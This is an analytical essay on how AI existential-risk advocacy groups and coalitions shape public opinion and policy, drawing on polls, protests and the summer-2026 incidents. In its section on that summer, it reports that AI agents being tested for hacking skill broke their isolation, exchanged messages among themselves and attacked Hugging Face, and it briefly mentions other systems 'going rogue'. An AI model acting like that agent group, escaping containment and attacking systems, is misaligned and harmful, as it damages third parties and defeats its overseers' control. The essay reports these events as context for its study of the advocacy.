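# How single advocacy organisations and coalitions shape public concern and policy on AI existential risk

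## The groups, the risk they warn of, and what counts as influence

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the early 2000s, but most of the groups that campaign on it are only a few years old. Since 2023 they have briefed lawmakers, marched past company offices and chained doors shut. They usually have little money and often disagree openly with each other. It is hard to tell how much they have changed what governments do, because developments in AI over the same period have also given governments plenty of reasons to act.

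### The warning and who disputes it

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all of them. Campaigners fear that such a system could have goals that conflict with human ones, and that nobody could correct it or switch it off. A marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said it "could potentially extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power".

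Some of the people who voice this fear build the technology. Morgan (2026), who followed the San Francisco activists for the magazine UnHerd, dates the public turn to 2023. In March of that year, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a letter asking companies to pause. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about AI, and weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. More recently, over 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*.

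Estimates of the danger vary too widely to establish how large it is. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a protest network that wants AI development halted, cites estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI notes that people who choose safety work probably already expect trouble, and that people who choose AI probably expect it to do good. Surveys also measure different things. In an MIT survey reported by Semafor, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risk categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030, but losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

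Many researchers reject the warning. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has dismissed it as ridiculous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, leaving time for ordinary regulation. Some AI ethics campaigners think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and some suspect companies of encouraging it because it makes their products sound powerful. PauseAI answers that, apart from a 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, the alarm came from academics and charities long before any company joined in, and that firms gain little by frightening their customers. This is a fair answer about where the alarm began, but it doesn't establish what companies have wanted from it since.

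### Organisations, coalitions and the movement

A single organisation is one body with its own staff, message and decisions, even if it has local chapters. A coalition is a set of separate organisations that act together on a stated demand, for instance by signing a letter, holding an event or sponsoring a bill. The movement is everyone who presses related demands, coordinated or not, including people who belong to no group.

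In a 2026 lawsuit described in UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, four American nonprofits acted as a coalition. The four, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to suspend work on the next generation of models until the companies prove that humans control the technology. Campaigners often use the word "coalition" more loosely. PauseAI US, a single nonprofit, calls itself "a coalition of all types of Americans", and a banner on the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page applies the word to the individuals who signed one of the institute's statements. Individuals who agree with each other have not had to negotiate a common position between organisations, which is the hard part of running a coalition.

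PauseAI is a borderline case between a single organisation and a coalition. It has one international entity and a number of national groups, which PauseAI says typically have their own legal entity, website and strategy. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, call this a federation in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Chapters may add to a small set of founding documents but may not contradict them, and the centre can revoke a chapter's licence to use the brand. Because the centre sets the demand and controls the brand, it makes sense to count PauseAI as a single organisation, though a loose one.

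Shared funding raises a similar difficulty. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also runs its own campaigns, is PauseAI's largest single funder. If both sign a letter, a lawmaker who counts them as two independent voices may be overcounting. However, the two have separate leaders, and shared funding doesn't prove that they make decisions together. Some charities also set up a second legal body to lobby, because American tax law limits how much they may lobby themselves. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, for example, are legally separate but work as one organisation for most purposes.

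### The main groups

| Type | Group | Since | Country | Demand | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest network | PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands, now international | A treaty to pause development of the most powerful general AI | Lawful protests, volunteer chapters, letters to lawmakers |
| Protest group | PauseAI US | 2024 | US | A pause on frontier AI until it is safe | Lawful protests, grassroots lobbying |
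| Protest campaign | Stop the AI Race | 2026 | US | A promise from each company head to pause if the others do | Marches on company offices |
| Direct action | Stop AI | 2024 | US | A permanent worldwide ban on AGI and superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking doors |
| Direct action | Pull the Plug | 2025–26 | UK | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI develops | Marches, disruption of industry events |
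| Lobbying and media | ControlAI | 2023 | UK | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, advertising, work with journalists |
| Advocacy and grants | Future of Life Institute | 2014 | US | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Open letters, grants, lobbying |
| Research and advocacy | Center for AI Safety | 2022 | US | Priority for extinction risk on a par with pandemics | Research, public statements |
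| Lobbying | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | US | Safety duties for AI developers | Lobbying, sponsorship of bills |
| Youth-founded advocacy | Encode | 2020 | US | Laws on AI safety and on harm to young people | Lobbying, sponsorship of bills |
| Legislative advocacy | Secure AI Project | by 2025 | US | Published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers | Help with drafting and passing state bills |
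| Lobbying | Americans for Responsible Innovation | by 2024 | US | Federal safeguards on AI | Lobbying of Congress |

In the table, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other terms are less settled. ControlAI, for example, defines superintelligence by its power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", while the usual definition is based on cognitive skill. A ban that used one definition could miss a system that the other would cover.

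Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* places Stop AI at the radical end of the activist groups and calls ControlAI the most professionalised. (Transformer discloses that FLI funds its publisher.) Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after PauseAI's leaders would not allow the illegal direct action they wanted. ControlAI is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI company, and holds no demonstrations.

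Pull the Plug comes from a different tradition, climate activism. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that one of its founders also co-founded Extinction Rebellion and that its demand for citizens' assemblies comes from such campaigns. People who worry about jobs or art can support that demand without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and some of them marched when Pull the Plug and PauseAI held a joint event in London in February 2026.

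The groups at the bottom of the table ask for much less than a pause. A law requiring companies to publish a safety plan would still let them build superintelligence. One of the movement's main disagreements is whether such a law is a step towards stopping them or a substitute for stopping them.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

The similar names of PauseAI and PauseAI US have misled even sympathisers. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had been organising on her own in the United States, registered PauseAI US in California in January 2024. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she stressed that her organisation was a separate legal entity. Yet in February 2026 PauseAI still listed it among its national chapters. *Best way to start a local group* is by someone who had volunteered for PauseAI,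 applied to start a chapter and realised only later that the application had gone to PauseAI US.

Around September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive announced in an email that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient posted the email as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. He cited the leadership's conduct, explaining that PauseAI accepts criticism of harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI had earlier argued for a softer tone in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, reasoning that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they cannot stop.

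The two are best treated as separate organisations from the start, because they had different leaders and made their own decisions. When older reports credit a protest or meeting to "PauseAI", the name may refer to either one.

### The policy ladder

Groups often speak of "impact" without saying on what. A headline and a statute are both results, but a long way apart. The policy ladder puts the steps in order, here with an invented example for each:

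1. **Attention:** a breakfast radio programme spends ten minutes on whether AI could escape human control.
2. **Public endorsement:** a member of parliament signs a statement in favour of a ban on superintelligence.
3. **Bill or amendment tabled** (in the British sense of put forward): she proposes that companies must report dangerous test results.
4. **Vote won:** parliament passes her amendment by nine votes.
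5. **Law in force:** the duty to report takes effect the following January.
6. **Law enforced:** a regulator fines a company that concealed a failed test.

Most efforts stall before the final step. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that by July 2026 legislators in 46 American states had introduced more than 1,800 bills related to AI, while the country still had no comprehensive federal law. Many of those bills deal with deepfakes, hiring or chatbots rather than extinction, but the gap is still a reason not to count introducing a bill as a victory. ControlAI's list of supportive British lawmakers likewise belongs on the second step.

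A bill may reach the top of the ladder after amendments have removed most of what its supporters wanted, so its text matters as well as the step it reaches. Stopping someone else's bill is also a form of influence, but it doesn't appear on the ladder. Governments can also act by executive order, without a vote in the legislature.

### Policy windows

Progress up the ladder tends to come in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the American government. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet, often after a disaster or a change of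 government. Someone with a finished proposal can then present it as a solution to the problem that is getting attention. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough.

On Kingdon's account, a small group can matter a great deal if it is ready at the right moment, and hardly at all otherwise. Da Rui and Fournes base PauseAI's strategy on this idea. They expect a triggering event to bring a surge of participation, and argue that only a movement that already has organisers in place can turn that surge into policy. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a group that is asking for funds before it has results. Kingdon's account also has a weakness as a test, because after any law passes, a historian can usually find a policy window that seems to explain it.

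### The attribution problem

A group's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group, and nobody can observe the latter. Suppose a parliament passes a law on frontier AI a year after a group began to campaign for one. The campaign may have caused the law, but an accident may have frightened ministers into acting whatever the campaigners did, or the minister may have wanted the law for years and welcomed the group's support.

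Events in 2026 show how hard it is to separate a campaign's influence from other causes. Semafor reported that President Trump floated further controls on AI after an OpenAI model went rogue and industry leaders joined calls for a pause. Either event could have influenced him, or both, or neither. Events also bring campaigns new recruits. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The movement and political interest would therefore grow together even if the movement had no effect on politicians.

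Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a politician supported a measure before a group first contacted her, the group didn't persuade her, so dates can rule out a claim of influence. They are much weaker evidence that a group did have influence. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists among the UK chapter's results that Google gave a British institute access to a model some months after PauseAI's open letter. The letter may have helped, but Google may equally have already planned to give access, or have responded to the institute's own requests.

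Comparison cases show what happened in similar places without a campaign, or in earlier campaigns on other issues, but it is hard to find cases that are similar enough. Activists cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's research on the success of nonviolent resistance, but *You can't trust violence* points out that those studies covered movements for independence or regime change. Demanding one regulation on one industry is different, and may require different tactics.

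Experiments deal with the problem best. Researchers show a message to a randomly chosen half of a sample, so any later difference between the halves must come from the message or from chance. But most experiments survey people soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether the opinion lasts, and even less about whether legislators notice it. Researchers also cannot randomly assign protest movements to countries.

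Decision-makers can also say what influenced them. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its stance but asked for more public support. If she meant it literally, that is direct evidence that a visible public following would help. But she may have been politely avoiding a promise, and the report comes from an organisation whose purpose is to supply public support. Politicians also have reason to say they listened to voters, which flatters them, and seldom have reason to credit a lobbyist. Private notes or drafts from the time are better evidence than recollections. If a sentence in a bill matches one that a group circulated months before, the case for influence is much stronger.

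Groups' reports of their own impact make up a large share of the available evidence and need the most caution. Groups publish them mainly when they need donations, so they have an incentive to list the letters that got an answer and leave out the ones that didn't. Several groups can also claim credit for the same law. On a fundraising page, PauseAI US counts its meetings and calls and claims a part in stopping federal preemption, a national rule that would bar states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Meeting counts are a measure of effort and don't show whether anyone in the meetings changed a vote.

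The same page says that most of the good the group does will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of ideas that count as respectable, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. This could well be true, but it is hard to test, because a milder law would seem to confirm it no matter who brought the law about, and if no law passed, the group could say the window was still moving.

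## How campaigns and events change public concern

A campaign message must get through several stages before it can put pressure on a politician. People must come across it (exposure) and believe it (belief). They must then give the issue weight compared with other issues (salience), which is different from how worried they tell pollsters they are. Some of them must then act, by signing a petition, joining a group or changing their vote. For AI existential risk, most of the drop-off seems to happen in the later stages. Most people in the United States and Britain now tell pollsters that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but few Americans rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, and far fewer join a group.

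### The open letters of 2023

Two open letters took the warning to a mass audience. In the first, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company within months. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no laboratory paused.

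The Center for AI Safety's statement that May was a single sentence about priorities and proposed no policy. That probably made it easier for Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio. Altman had not signed the March letter. News organisations around the world reported that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the issue very carefully.

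The letters won exposure, but their effect on belief is much less clear. In a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an American polling organisation, 76% of voters already thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the two figures can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that three more years of campaigning persuaded many more people. Most people who were open to the idea may have accepted it by the end of 2023.

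### What people say they believe

Recent polls have produced very different results on what sounds like a single question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) gives a figure of 27% for voters surveyed about eight months later by The Argument, an American magazine.

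The best recent comparison between countries is a six-country survey that the polling firm Public First ran for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers the American answers, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* covers those from Britain and the other countries.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
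| Yahoo News/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
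| Politico/Public First, in Digi24 | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 UK adults | Same question | Nearly two-thirds at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions are paraphrased. Someone can be concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely, which helps to explain why Quinnipiac's figure is the highest and The Argument's is the lowest. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the rise from 27% to 63% between June and September is not evidence that people changed their minds over the summer.

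Politico's majority also depends on including people who saw only a moderate risk. Of the Americans in its sample, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the last group, the total falls from 63% to 37%. Across all six countries, an average of 12% chose "almost certainly", according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

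Some survey questions push respondents towards an answer. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress had pollsters ask 2,000 American adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, and the question gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. Despite these examples, 37% said no or were unsure. The question was also about people misusing AI, whereas campaigners against superintelligence mostly warn of AI that nobody controls. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

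Polls differ on which generation is more worried about AI. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the share of likely voters who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the opposite pattern on a similar question, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The institute recruited volunteers from online panels, while Annenberg used a probability-based panel, which is usually more reliable. An advocacy group that relied on only one of these polls to choose its audience could easily target the less worried generation by mistake.

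### Support for a pause depends on the alternative

Both supporters and opponents of a pause can find a poll in which most people agree with them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which itself campaigns for such limits, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Politico's poll asked respondents to choose between saying that AI was already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue for its benefits. Americans chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Among the countries polled, support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%.

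When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, 47% preferred to slow development and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, also found that the public wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

The AI Policy Institute's poll shows the effect most clearly, because it paired the same few policies against each other. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026:

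- A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory safety standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%.
- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.

Support for a ban was three times as high, at 63%, when the only alternative was to do nothing. The institute interprets this as opposition to unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition, which seems right but incomplete. Lawmakers can nearly always offer a milder measure, so the 63% probably overstates the support a ban would have in practice. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That figure is probably too high as well, because people tend to agree with statements presented without a counterargument. But if nobody can yet demonstrate such control, a standard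 requiring it would have the same effect as a ban. Some of the disagreement between supporters of "standards" and supporters of a "ban" may therefore be about what the policy is called.

Small changes in a poll question's wording also affect the result, so a sympathetic pollster can gain several points without asking anything dishonest. After the March 2023 letter, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI development, using three versions of the question, and between 58% and 61% supported it. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Other researchers wrote only that "some" leaders had signed, added the view of leaders who disagreed, and estimated support at 51%.

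About 53% of Britons would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for a safer approach to AI, according to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026). Irtafax reports that almost half of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought the United States should keep its lead even at some risk. Among the same voters, 44% supported a pause in AI development and 40% preferred to carry on.

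### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. They were roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but the figures suggest that people who thought extinction likely were only slightly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a leading political issue. If so, a campaign that only persuades more people of the danger will gain very few committed voters.

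Lack of news is an unlikely explanation. In Annenberg's survey of June and July, 76% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, though they may not have heard that it could kill everyone. Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. They compare it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

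Some people may also give AI little thought because they feel powerless over it. A truck driver told the Associated Press that he couldn't do anything to control AI. Few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), so worried voters may see no way to express their worry in a vote. And some people who tell a pollster that AI will destroy humanity may mostly be saying that they dislike it.

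Continuing to use AI is weaker evidence that people's stated fears of it are insincere. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. People can therefore consistently fear the technology and use it to write an email.

Public opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, can change quickly. Annenberg found that opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% in its February and March survey to 61% in the one that ended on 19 July. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and opposition rose just as much among them. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People seem to have become more opposed to data centres in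 their area without changing their view of AI in general. That may help groups that campaign against data centres, but it doesn't show that the new opponents have started to worry about extinction.

### What message experiments can test

A campaign can't tell from poll figures whether its own message changed anyone's mind; it needs an experiment. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the best-known experiment on this subject and published it in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested AI ethics campaigners' complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, such as biased algorithms.

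In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained by far the larger concern whichever headlines people saw.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI. It doesn't fully answer the complaint, because extinction could still crowd out bias in legislative hearings and newspapers, where time and space are limited. The experiment also measured only beliefs. A person can become more worried about catastrophe without ranking AI any higher among political issues or acting on that worry.

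Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to study what it calls the "mobilization gap" between passive concern and active participation. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, it planned to divide representative samples in the United States and Britain among eight conditions, with messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It would then compare how many people said they would act and how many took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a group. Measuring real steps is considerably better than asking about intentions, because people can easily say they will join a campaign and then not do so.

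The proposal's weakness is its small sample, with a budget for about 1,600 participants. Even if that means 1,600 in each country, each condition would have only about 200 people. If roughly half of them said yes, two messages would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before the researchers could rule out chance. The design would probably miss a 3 or 4 point increase in support, which could be well worth having in a national campaign.

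Social Change Lab has singled out autonomous weapons as the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Ordinary polling gives this idea only limited support. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 54% of 1,976 American adults were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets without human involvement. But 56% were very concerned about misinformation, and all six listed dangers scored between 53% and 56%, with a margin of error of 2 points. The list did not include extinction. A poll measures existing worry, while an experiment measures how much a message adds to it, so the poll and Social Change Lab's claim could both be right.

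Weapons do stand out in how widely people agree on a remedy. In the same survey, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with identical support among Democrats and Republicans. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, from a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobby group. Both polls date from early 2026, when the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over this issue, although 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

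Campaigning against autonomous weapons is a risky strategy for a group that wants to stop superintelligence. Someone can support a ban on these weapons and see no danger in a more capable chatbot, so the campaign may recruit people to a different cause.

### The summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

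The AI company employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards one of his colleagues, a senior safety researcher, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than one in ten. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of a slowdown.

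PauseAI's weekly sign-ups rose around these dates, doubling to about 100 after the breach and reaching 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures come from a Guardian article, which Formosa Deportiva reposted. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits them to the same article.

PauseAI gained about 50 extra volunteers a week after hundreds of AI agents broke into a company, but surprisingly, it gained nearly 600 after Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the future. The warning may have had more effect because the breach had already made it believable, or because a person who gives up a job at Anthropic is more compelling than a security report. PauseAI also held protests in London, Paris and Berlin that same week, which may account for some of the 681 sign-ups.

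This makes it hard to treat events and advocacy as rival explanations. The breach was an accident, but Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter were attempts to persuade people, made by insiders who didn't need a campaign group to get attention. The summer is better evidence that credible messengers are persuasive than that persuasion doesn't matter.

The polls show much less movement than the sign-ups. Annenberg's second survey ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents, so it mostly measures opinion before the story broke. Politico and CBS polled within ten days of Coxon's resignation, but a single poll can't show a change.

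Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question in March and at the end of September. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The question was not about extinction, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers. In Britain there are some signs of a shift. After a week of warnings, YouGov published its polling under the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

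Opinion was already changing before that summer, but more slowly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) tables, the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, partly because fewer people had no opinion.

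Sign-ups to AI campaign groups can rise sharply while polls stay steady, because the number of people joining can be too small for a poll to detect. If 100,000 American adults joined such groups tomorrow, a poll of 2,000 people would on average include fewer than one of them. A group can grow many times over when a few people who were already worried decide to act. This growth is encouraging for a small organisation, but a politician reading the national polls would see no change.

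### Why organisers might still matter

PauseAI UK expects to grow mainly because of AI progress itself. In its model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned, and more people reach that threshold as AI improves. Those people then search for a group, and they can tell from PauseAI's name what it wants. PauseAI UK does not think persuading more of the public is its main strength, partly because other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication.

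The summer's sign-ups fit this model well, but Annenberg's figures fit it less well. AI systems improved considerably between February and July, yet Americans' general view of AI did not worsen. The public may not notice progress until it produces an incident or a frightened insider. The plan to wait for events also relies on somebody else to do the persuading. If every group waited, fewer people would be ready to believe the worst when an event came.

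Da Rui and Fournes give the usual reason for funding a campaign group even if events do the recruiting, which is that organisers must already be in place when an event comes. In August, WeMove Europe had a petition online for a temporary pause, built around that summer's incidents. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) presents a hack by Meta's AI as the third case in a few weeks of a system going rogue. A group that first had to find staff and supporters could hardly have moved so fast. But WeMove Europe campaigns on many issues, so its example supports having some campaign group ready, not necessarily one devoted to AI risk.

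Croatia offers a weak comparison. The news from London and San Francisco reached Croatia too, but srednja.hr reports that nobody there had yet organised a protest against AI. This is consistent with the idea that news leads to action only when people organise it, though Croatians may simply be less interested.

PauseAI UK's own experience is better evidence. Its director, Joseph Miller, has said that attendance at its protests always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising them, and that one in February 2025 was smaller because he was busy. Public worry about AI had presumably not fallen that month. Miller is not a neutral source, but he has little to gain by admitting that he was partly responsible for the lower turnout.

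Organisers also have to keep the people who sign up. Earlier in 2026 Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably turn up when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. Compared with those numbers, 681 sign-ups in one week across the whole network is a lot of people to train and find work for. Some will have signed up in alarm and lost interest by October. The number still volunteering a year later will be a better measure of PauseAI's influence than the number who joined in the week of Coxon's warning.

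## How protests signal public support to politicians

Politicians can learn from a poll that most voters worry about AI, but not how many would give up a day to protest about it. Several groups have marched to show politicians that people who fear AI existential risk exist, agree on a demand and will keep turning up. Their largest marches have drawn a few hundred people, while most research on whether protests work concerns movements of hundreds of thousands or millions.

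### Tilly's four signals

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), argued that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means participants seem respectable and deserving of a hearing, perhaps because they behave calmly or bring clergy and children. Unity means they visibly want the same thing. Commitment means they accept some inconvenience, such as standing in the rain or coming back every month.

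Suppose 200 people gather outside a legislator's office to ask for a ban on superintelligence. If they are local teachers and shopkeepers, she has reason to think that ordinary voters share their concern. If half of them actually want a data centre cancelled, she can't tell which promise would satisfy them. If they all came from outside her constituency, none of them can vote against her.

Politicians can learn about public support from the size of a protest because taking part takes time and effort. In political scientist Susanne Lohmann's 1993 model, a leader discounts the activists who would have turned up anyway and changes policy only when turnout exceeds what the leader expected from them. On this view, a protest of 200 people could exceed expectations in a small town but fall short of them in a capital city.

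Strengthening one signal can weaken another. Inviting people with other worries about AI makes a protest larger but less united, and a hunger strike shows great commitment but may make the strikers look extreme.

### PauseAI's case for a constituency

A constituency here means voters who visibly care about an issue and may vote on it. PauseAI's leaders think good briefings lead nowhere mainly because politicians see no such constituency. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate this with an imaginary member of the European Parliament (MEP). An expert from ControlAI briefs her and she more or less believes him, but she does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting and none of her voters has ever written to her about the issue. If voters had been writing steadily for six months, she could have acted on the same briefing and defended her decision to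 colleagues.

Fournes, who used to work in finance, also compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does will usually keep his clients, but one who loses money alone will not. Politicians who warn about extinction before their colleagues do take a similar risk. A visible movement means they aren't warning alone, which could help them even if it wins them no votes.

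The main real case comes from a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support. In their summary, da Rui and Fournes write that an MEP at the conference "could not act without public support". This is a stronger claim than the one they later attribute to Bricmont by name, since a politician who wants more support may still be able to act without it.

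The same conference also produced some evidence against the theory. Eight of the Parliament's 720 MEPs attended. According to da Rui and Fournes, the event led Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards restrictions on development beyond certain capability levels. He did so without waiting for mass public support, though PauseAI could reasonably reply that turning the suggestion into law would be harder.

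In the comments on Da Rui and Fournes's post, a sympathetic critic at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, raised a bigger counterexample: the American government had temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public campaign for a ban. Fournes conceded that it is too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. His narrower claim is that a binding, lasting and international pause needs one, because a new executive can lift a ban as quickly as the last one imposed it. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that countries agreed to international limits on human cloning without a strong constituency, but they argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it.

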